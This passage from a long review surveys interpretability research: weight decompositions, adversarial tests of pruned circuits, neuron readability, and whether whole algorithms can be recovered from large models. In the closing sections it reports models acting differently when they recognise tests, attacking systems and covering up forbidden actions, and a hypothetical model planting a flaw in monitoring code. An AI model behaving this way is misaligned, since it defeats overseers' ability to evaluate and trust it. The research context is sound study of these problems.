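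The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. In a third behaviour, which depends more on the words, a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" combines with a key piece for "it", so the model attends from the verb back to "it". This mechanism is crude and sometimes picks an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

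Such pairs explain why the model attends to a particular token, which an attribution graph with frozen attention can't do. There are also only 720 possible pairs to examine, because the layer has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces.

### Editing emoticons

If a piece corresponds to a real mechanism, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and "=)", but much less to the same characters elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the one that raises the score of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, without further training.

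The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects at the same level of success. With only ten, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The comparison somewhat favours LoRA, since the researchers used the VPD piece to find LoRA's training examples. But they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces that seemed to handle only emoticons, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours would be this easy to edit.

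### How six pieces can mislead

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces needed for this one prediction. Their first search ignored the adversary and simply removed everything outside the proposed circuit. It found six pieces, which form two paths:

- One path carries a female signal from "princess" to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. It relies on the model's general tendency to attend to the previous token.
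- The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Removing the last piece in the first path from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

They then ran a second search that required the circuit to survive adversarial masking. It kept 150 pieces. The table gives the probability of "her" for both circuits:

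| Circuit | Other pieces removed | Other pieces masked at random | Other pieces masked by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four steps of adversarial search destroyed the small circuit's prediction. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't suppress other parts of the model that would produce something else. Those parts are missing in the first column, so they don't need to be suppressed. This also explains how six pieces can be more confident than the whole model. Random masks didn't reveal the problem, and a search that used only random masks found a 14-piece circuit that failed in the same way.

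The larger circuit is more faithful but much less readable. Bushnaq and colleagues traced its two strongest paths, which are nearly the same as the six pieces, and didn't try to explain the rest. On "The prince lost", the same kind of search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the princess circuit's 150 at the same positions. This overlap is encouraging for efforts to combine explanations of separate prompts.

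### What this means for ordinary pruning

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work on circuits. Edge pruning, for example, sets everything outside the circuit to values from a corrupted prompt, and the search for circuits in weight-sparse models sets it to averages. Both methods test the circuit with the rest of the model in one artificial state. In normal use, the rest is active and may push the output towards other answers.

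A second example shows that the problem doesn't depend on an adversary. After "< u , v", the full model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" lowered this to 0.015, so the model clearly needs that output. But when the researchers removed the same pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces, with everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed close to 1. It fell to 0.021 only when the adversary controlled the outside pieces. The simple test would have led a researcher to discard an attention layer that the model depends on.

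This is a strong argument against calling a small pruned circuit complete, but a weaker one against calling it sufficient under the stated ablation, which is all that some studies claim. The researchers tested a few prompts in one small model and didn't run the adversary on the published circuits in GPT-2. A search on a single prompt may also exploit noise that would average out over many texts. The larger princess circuit withstood a search of the same length, but it had been trained to do so.

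Even a fully robust circuit would not yet be a program, because its graph isn't enough to calculate the output without running the original model. The graph gives estimates of how strongly one piece influences another, but it doesn't specify how the pieces combine in the MLP's nonlinear functions.

### Mechanisms that are always in use

VPD finds pieces that the model doesn't need on most tokens. This could be a serious limitation if the most important mechanisms are active most of the time. For example, a mechanism that steers a model's answers towards a hidden goal might affect a large share of the tokens the model generates.

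VPD can find a frequently used mechanism, as it did with the previous-token pieces, which are important almost everywhere. Separating several frequent mechanisms from one another is harder. Suppose a layer has two mechanisms, each used independently on half of all tokens. If each has its own piece, the model needs an average of one piece per token. If both pieces mix the two mechanisms, the model needs both pieces whenever it uses either mechanism, which is 75 per cent of the time. The average rises to 1.5 pieces per token, so the importance penalty favours the correct split.

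If the model always uses the two mechanisms together, both splits need two pieces equally often, so the penalty doesn't favor the correct one. Between these extremes, VPD should in theory be able to separate the mechanisms, but nobody has shown that its training would succeed in practice.

### Cheaper decompositions

VPD takes a lot of compute. For this small model, it needed 400,000 training steps and an importance network much larger than the model itself. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts.

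Yan and colleagues avoid the importance network altogether. Their sparse weight decomposition approximates each matrix as a product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

$$W \approx AB .$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a rank-one piece that reads from and writes to a limited number of dimensions. This method limits each piece's connections, unlike VPD, which limits how many pieces the model needs on each input.

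The method needed a few thousand tokens to closely approximate one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, while a transcoder needed about a million. At the same approximation quality, its circuits for four standard tasks, including greater-than and indirect object identification, had far fewer connections than the transcoder's. The pattern also held for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 400 times the size of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Yan and colleagues couldn't get the original VPD to approximate a single matrix closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a modified version, which also needed more connections than the method did.

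They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. The loss was 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used 140 times as many tokens, not counting GPT-2's pretraining.

These circuits are easier to obtain than VPD's, but the evidence for them is weaker in one respect. Yan and colleagues tested them by setting all the unselected pieces to their averages or to zero. The six-piece explanation of "her" passed the same kind of test.

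## Are a model's own neurons readable enough?

MLP neurons are already units of the model's computation, so researchers can study them without the extra training that dictionaries and weight decompositions need. A circuit made of neurons also has no reconstruction error. In 2026, several teams argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon.

### Why researchers left neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons researchers moved away from neurons: many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Neurons also scored poorly in early tests. The median neuron scored 0 in Bricken and colleagues' blind test, and a 2023 OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons found only about 1.7 per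 cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is only one reason a neuron can respond to several things. Superposition had seemed to explain all such responses, and dictionaries had seemed to be the remedy. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features without superposition, since the features are perpendicular and don't outnumber the neurons. A rotation would be enough to separate them.

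### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the wrong numbers. In Llama and most other recent models, an MLP computes

$$h_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k h_k\, w_k .$$

Here *h*ₖ is the activation of neuron *k*, and *w*ₖ is the fixed direction along which it writes. SiLU is a smooth function that acts as a gate by mapping strongly negative values close to zero. The second factor can make the activation positive or negative.

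Earlier work built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations *h* instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that features tend to line up with neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Features have no similar reason to line up with the coordinates of the output.

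They also switched from integrated gradients to relevance patching. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. With this change, neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. SAE latents had also done no better than raw coordinates in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

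The connections were much less compact. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest edges between them, but had to keep about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80 per cent of the preference. That is too many to read as a set of rules, even though the task is only to choose between words such as "is" and "are".

In a second experiment, they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

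These groups match the ones Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. This agreement across two models and two kinds of unit is good evidence that the intermediate steps are real. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the experiment doesn't show what the other 234 contribute.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

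In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenges the evidence that made researchers expect unreadable neurons. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*. The essay's working hypothesis is that networks group related things together, and that the famous examples of unrelated things sharing a neuron were mistakes.

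One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces and flames also raise its activation, while round objects lower it.

The other example is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. In the new reading, those neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination that would recover the car feature, although the superposition account had assumed that one did. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

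Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for most of the confusing neurons in its late layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a model with newer architectural features and the same size and training data. According to 高, Cammarata also tested what happens when neurons are scarce by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons covered broader concepts but were still readable. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

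This is good evidence that a crowded network doesn't have to combine unrelated concepts. It is consistent with the toy models in which five features shared two dimensions, because those models had to reconstruct each feature separately. An image classifier can merge similar curves if it doesn't need to tell them apart.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, reports that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, though, so this result may not apply to newer architectures.

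### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to understand, but people can find a link between almost any two things after the fact. Predicting a neuron's later responses from its earlier ones would be more convincing.

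The essay also gives estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles:

| Estimated share of poles | Jobs |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on the thresholds. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if we ignore its weak activations, but several if we count them and treat steam engines as a separate subject. The figures also depend on the tool. One tool gave this neuron unrelated jobs because it analyzed only the preceding text and did not account for the neuron often predicting the word "boat".

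Two researchers could therefore agree about every neuron and still report very different percentages. It is more useful to ask how well a description predicts what a neuron does.

### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The team first kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2 per cent of the activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

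Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from their strong activations, although a 2.9 per cent rise in loss isn't negligible.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the resulting small circuits into modes, each with its own computational role. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron was mainly for Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

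AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Task, given only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95 per cent accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be restored |
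| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and predictions based on its description are 95 per cent accurate for both active and inactive passages. Among a thousand ordinary passages, the description would pick out about one correctly and about fifty wrongly.

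The second test measures how well predicted activations can replace the real ones. Ablating a neuron raises the loss, and substituting the predicted activations lowers it again. The 73 per cent is a share of the maximum recoverable loss, not of the whole rise. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this could be recovered, the description would recover 0.0058, or 58 per cent of the rise. The figure also measures recovery from removing a neuron, so it doesn't mean that a full set of descriptions could reproduce 73 per cent of the model.

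All these results depend on the text used. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. This is reasonable because researchers want explanations mainly for situations where they can't already guess what a model will do.

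### What neurons add to the output

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing in all of them. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the residual stream. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

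Shone and Dunlap base their answers to the three old objections on what neurons output as well as on what activates them. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

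Facts were indeed spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. There is little reason to expect a separate neuron for each fact. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed MLPs that store *F* facts using a number of weights proportional to *F* log *F*, the best possible rate. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, so an MLP can store many more facts than it has neurons.

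In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are good reasons to study neurons, although a neuron can be a useful detector even if nobody knows what algorithm it is part of.

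### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues' pruning result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

The share fell as models grew in all four families of dense models, which don't use experts. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply:

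| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts make it much harder to explain everything that contributes to a prediction. They are still consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could use 286,000 perfectly readable neurons on one token. The contrast with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement is smaller than it looks, because that circuit only had to preserve a choice between two verb forms, while these neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

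The study also suggests that the original 7.8 per cent may not be typical. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent.

Dividing neurons among experts can also make them look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, most of that expert's neurons will seem to be about code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

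### Superposition in the residual stream

A model with readable neurons could still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 12 MLPs have 36,864 neurons that all write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular.

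Linsefors expects that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, which yielded fewer live MLP pieces than there were neurons.

Some evidence suggests that models correct such errors. To compute with overlapping features, a model must suppress the false readings they cause without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore tolerate a small change in an arbitrary direction better than one along a feature. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* tests this prediction by changing activations in the residual stream. The models tolerated small changes, but less well along the directions of candidate features. This supports superposition in the stream, though thresholds could produce a similar pattern without superposition,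 because an arbitrary change is spread thinly over many features.

### Readable parts with unreadable connections

Superposition in the residual stream makes connections between neurons hard to interpret, even if every neuron has a clear description. As with latents, the dot product of one neuron's write direction and a later neuron's read direction can be large even when the two neurons are unrelated.

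*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be. The researchers rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output scores. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output score promotes "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

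To find the connections that matter, they estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The vector *a* contains the amount that the connection adds to each token's output score, and the variance gives more weight to tokens with a higher probability *p*. The variance is therefore low if the connection only promotes tokens that have almost no chance of being chosen. By this measure, the "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN".

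Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. But the model still had more helpful connections than weights. These experiments used latents, so the numbers could differ for neurons, but neurons connect through the same narrow stream.

Readable neurons would help in recovering a program mainly because they are the same units on every prompt. Researchers wouldn't have to decide which latents in different graphs stand for the same step, and they would know the exact formula for each neuron. For example, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that are used in several kinds of addition.

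A list of neuron descriptions, like any list of features, would show that a model represents Texas and is about to name a capital, but it wouldn't specify how the model combines hundreds of such signals or what combined effect their weak activations have on unusual inputs. It would also leave out attention, so it couldn't explain how an induction head finds the token to copy.

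## Could whole algorithms be recovered from the largest models?

Olah compared a network's weights to a compiled program, and reverse engineers turn compiled programs back into source code. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* adds that researchers have complete access to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns. Goodfire has a commercial interest in optimism, but its claim about access is correct.

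Full recovery also depends on five further claims:

1. Large models compute many of their answers by algorithms, and don't only retrieve stored associations.
2. Those algorithms are short enough for people to state.
3. Researchers can merge findings on single prompts into general rules.
4. Machines can do most of the labour.
5. Researchers can verify the result.

### Algorithms and associations

The best evidence that models use algorithms is that they reuse the same parts on different problems. For example, Llama-3.1-8B adds months and hours with the same neurons it uses to add plain numbers, which memorised answers wouldn't explain. But a model can use both an algorithm and memorisation to produce a single answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas.

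Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes, as a general hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Nobody has tested this on a representative sample of a large model's behaviour. Many successes come from tasks such as arithmetic, where researchers already knew roughly what an algorithm would look like. Other tasks, such as naming the author of a novel, may need only a lookup. The hypothesis is well supported for some behaviours, but we don't know what share of behaviours it holds for.

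### Can the description be short?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that whole algorithms can be recovered from the largest models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that we shouldn't expect to compress one into an explanation a person can grasp. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would likewise study a model's large-scale patterns of activity instead of its neurons and circuits.

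A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, about as much as two million books of a million characters each. If compression removed 99.9 per cent of that as redundant, the rest would still fill 2,000 books.

Much of this must be knowledge, and an algorithm that uses a lot of knowledge can still be short. For example, a short program can search a library catalogue with millions of entries. Defenders of full recovery can therefore look for short procedures that act on a large store of facts. However, skill at language may consist of millions of small rules rather than a short procedure. Even a circuit for choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" needed about 100,000 connections in Llama 3.1 8B.

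Short explanations have also left out much of what models can do, as a sceptic objected in the older debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a model with one sparse autoencoder inserted usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing circuits of latents requires dictionaries at several layers, which may lose more of the model's performance.

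Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large dictionaries and weight-sparse models, largely agreed. In a reply to Bushnaq, Gao proposed also measuring progress by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient explanations for when each latent is active. This measure is closely related to description length, because describing a latent with a hundred exceptions takes a hundred clauses.

Cammarata, who is more optimistic, trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

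If this holds up, it removes the worry that larger models are more tangled. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would still stand, because a clearly written description could still fill 2,000 books. A program for a whole large model would probably be too long for a person to read from start to finish. Short programs for particular behaviours remain possible, and a full recovery would have to be a very large collection of them.

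### From single prompts to general rules

Attribution graphs from different prompts are hard to merge because different latents may do the same job. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, argues in AXRP's episode *41* (2025) that researchers should look for mechanisms in the weights instead. The weights are the same on every prompt, so two explanations can refer to the same parts without anyone matching them up. The results so far are mixed. The robust circuits for "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" shared more than half their pieces, but nobody has turned the shared pieces into a rule.

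It is also unclear what should count as one circuit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that training selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms. It concludes that the real source of confusion is the details this idea takes for granted, such as where one circuit ends and another begins. Researchers face the same problem when they merge two graphs and must decide whether the graphs show one mechanism or two similar ones.

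A practical test is whether a single rule predicts the effects of interventions on both prompts and on new ones. The addition circuit in Llama passes a version of this test across four kinds of question. Few other findings in large models have been tested as broadly.

### Computation across many tokens

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token. But large models now do much of their work by writing long chains of reasoning and using tools such as web search. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far from achievable.

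A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it outputs a token. It can continue a longer calculation by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. If *f* gives the model's probabilities for the next token, each token *s* comes from

$$s_{t+1} \sim f(s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

and then becomes part of the next input.

Suppose a model factors 391 by trying primes in order. It writes that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing by 7 leaves 6, and continues until it finds that 17 × 23 = 391. A graph for the token "6" might explain how the model calculated that remainder, but it wouldn't show that the model tries the primes in order or what makes it stop.

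In principle, a full program for *f* would also cover computation over many tokens. The text so far determines the model's activations, and results from tools arrive as more text, so a researcher could run the program in a loop, as one runs the model. Computation over many tokens is a serious objection to explaining models with single graphs, but it doesn't prove that full recovery is impossible.

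A readable rule for one token may explain little about what happens over thousands of them. Errors also accumulate. If a program has a 99.9 per cent chance of predicting each token correctly, and its errors are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of matching every token of a 1,000-token answer. Many mismatches would change only the wording, but one wrong remainder in a calculation could change the result.

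When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can read the steps, which makes some long computations easier to follow than a single pass through the model. This advantage may be shrinking, because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the algorithm is then computed in the activations, and researchers need circuits to see it.

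### How much of the work can agents do?

People can't do this work by hand. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on this kind of research. If a model has ten million neurons and a person needs an hour to understand each one, the work would take one person 5,000 years at 2,000 hours a year, or the whole field 25 to 50 years. Explaining how the neurons work together would take longer still.

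AI agents already do some of this work. Google DeepMind says researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out, and counts this as a success of the field. Cammarata also wants to study neurons and circuits directly, using agents to test explanations with large-scale experiments.

Agents' performance depends heavily on the task. Their descriptions of neurons reached 95 per cent accuracy on a fairly easy test, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only moderately better than chance at picking which of several similar latents affected an answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an agent look for a hidden goal they had trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts.

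Newer agents are much more capable, so the auditing figures probably understate what agents can do now. But none of these tests required an agent to recover a complete algorithm, which is harder because a mistake in one step can invalidate the rest. If an explanation has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the whole explanation has about a 60 per cent chance of being correct.

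### Checking what the agents find

Agents could also produce wrong explanations faster than people can check them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how different groups of neuroscientists reached different results from the same data and research question. A thousand agents could likewise reach different explanations of the same language model. If researchers keep the best-looking explanation, they may choose one that fits by chance.

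Interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can rerun a network exactly and change any part of it. One group of agents could propose explanations, and another could test them on new prompts with interventions the first group didn't choose. Google DeepMind gives an example of a claim specific enough to fail such a test. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

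Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity, but it may still be impractical to measure. Proofs that cover every input work only for small networks, and adversarial tests have exposed failures in small circuits that passed ordinary tests. In a large model, researchers can often show that an explanation is wrong but have no practical way to show that it is right on every input.

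### Why two laboratories changed course

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in 2025 that researchers would succeed at interpretability before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had moved away from this kind of goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on concrete tasks, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026.

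Some of Google DeepMind's reasons concern feasibility. Besides the problem of long computations, the team points to four obstacles:

- Features may be in superposition across several layers at once.
- Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models compensate for the removal of a part, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, so interventions give unclear results.
- Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the largest systems.

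Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision is probably dead. He sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Other reasons concern urgency. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it puts substantial probability on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within two to five years. Researchers can also usefully study some behaviors of current models now, without first explaining the whole model.

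Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference while the model ran, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 per cent. This made the test more informative, although nobody knew in detail how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

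The first reasons Lindsey gives for Anthropic's shift are also about urgency. Models are writing down less of their reasoning, so researchers need ways to monitor activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think at different levels of abstraction.

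A laboratory that expects AGI in three years may sensibly drop a ten-year project even if the project would succeed, so the change of course is weaker evidence against full recovery than it first appears. The obstacles DeepMind met are also evidence against it, but the team still calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepts that more time and investment might make it work.

Others are still interested in that bet. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, far fewer than on reverse-engineering. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

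### Is the pragmatic approach enough?

Gao argued for continuing this work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A programmer whose program fails can print a few values and guess at the cause, or use a debugger to see what the program is doing. Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanisms would similarly expose mistaken assumptions that are hard to detect from its behaviour. Gao also thinks this understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, because researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it will stop working.

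*the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that pursuing task scores can come at the expense of understanding. Interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, so the projects that survive are those that score highest on the chosen task, which may not be the ones that explain the most. The essay also criticises tools that describe activations in words, because they can make up the thoughts that researchers are trying to monitor.

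But a field without such tasks can also waste years. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations, and learned more when it asked what the autoencoders were useful for.

The disagreement is partly about which tasks to choose. Google DeepMind accepts tasks that directly test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Someone who had recovered a program should do very well on these tasks. But if a simple classifier can solve a short-term task, researchers working on it have no reason to look for the program.

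### What partial recovery is good for

Even if full recovery fails, dictionaries can still suggest hypotheses. They have helped researchers find hidden goals and planning in models, as well as signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

Partial results can also help explain an incident. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. It might have done so deliberately or because it was confused, and the right response depends on which. An investigator can settle this with enough evidence about what caused that action, without recovering the model's whole algorithm.

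Some newer tools are designed to give this kind of limited view. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages gradients over many token positions to produce one linear map for each layer. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so an improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and learns how much weight to give each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though it doesn't show how the model computes them.

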